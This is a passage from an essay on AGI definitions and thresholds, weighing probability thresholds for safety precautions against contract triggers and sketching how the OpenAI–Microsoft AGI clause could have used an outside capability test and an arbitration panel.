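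Suppose unnecessary safety precautions would cost a company $100 million, and missing a dangerous ability would cost society $10 billion. The company should then take precautions once the probability that its system has the ability passes 100 ÷ (100 + 10,000), or about 1 per cent. In a contract where a wrong verdict either way moves $10 billion from one company to the other, the threshold is 50 per cent. Even if everyone agreed on a single definition of AGI, it could hardly serve both purposes, because the safety rule should take effect on evidence far too weak for the contract.

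This is also why it makes sense to combine triggers. A compute threshold is often wrong, but if crossing it only obliges a company to test its model, a false alarm does little harm. The test result can then determine whether the company has to take expensive precautions.

### How the AGI clause could have worked

The AGI clause used one word both to end payments to Microsoft and to keep AGI under nonprofit control. A date or a total sum can end the payments, as in the 2026 contract, but the companies put nothing in place of the nonprofit's control.

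A capability threshold could have preserved some of that control. For example, the contract could have withheld from Microsoft any model that can do a month of an OpenAI researcher's work without help. The threshold would also need a success rate, because a model like Astra can work alone for much longer if it is allowed to fail half the time. An outside laboratory named in the contract would run the tests on unpublished tasks, and any change to the tests would apply only to later models.

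The companies could have borrowed the rest from the credit-default committees. Each company would choose half the panel for a fixed term, before either had a model to argue about. The panel would need a supermajority, and if it did not reach one within 60 days, outside experts would decide. Until then, Microsoft would keep the models it already had and wait for the new one, so neither company could gain much by stalling. Microsoft would lose some revenue if the panel was wrong, but a model released to Microsoft too early would be very hard to take back.

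This version also has weaknesses. In 2019 nobody knew which abilities would matter, so a list written then might have looked as dated by 2026 as the Loebner medal. The companies would have had to renew the list every year or two, and Microsoft could have refused unless OpenAI gave up something else. Keeping the old list in force until both sides agreed on a new one would have weakened that threat, but the companies would sometimes have tested models for the wrong abilities.
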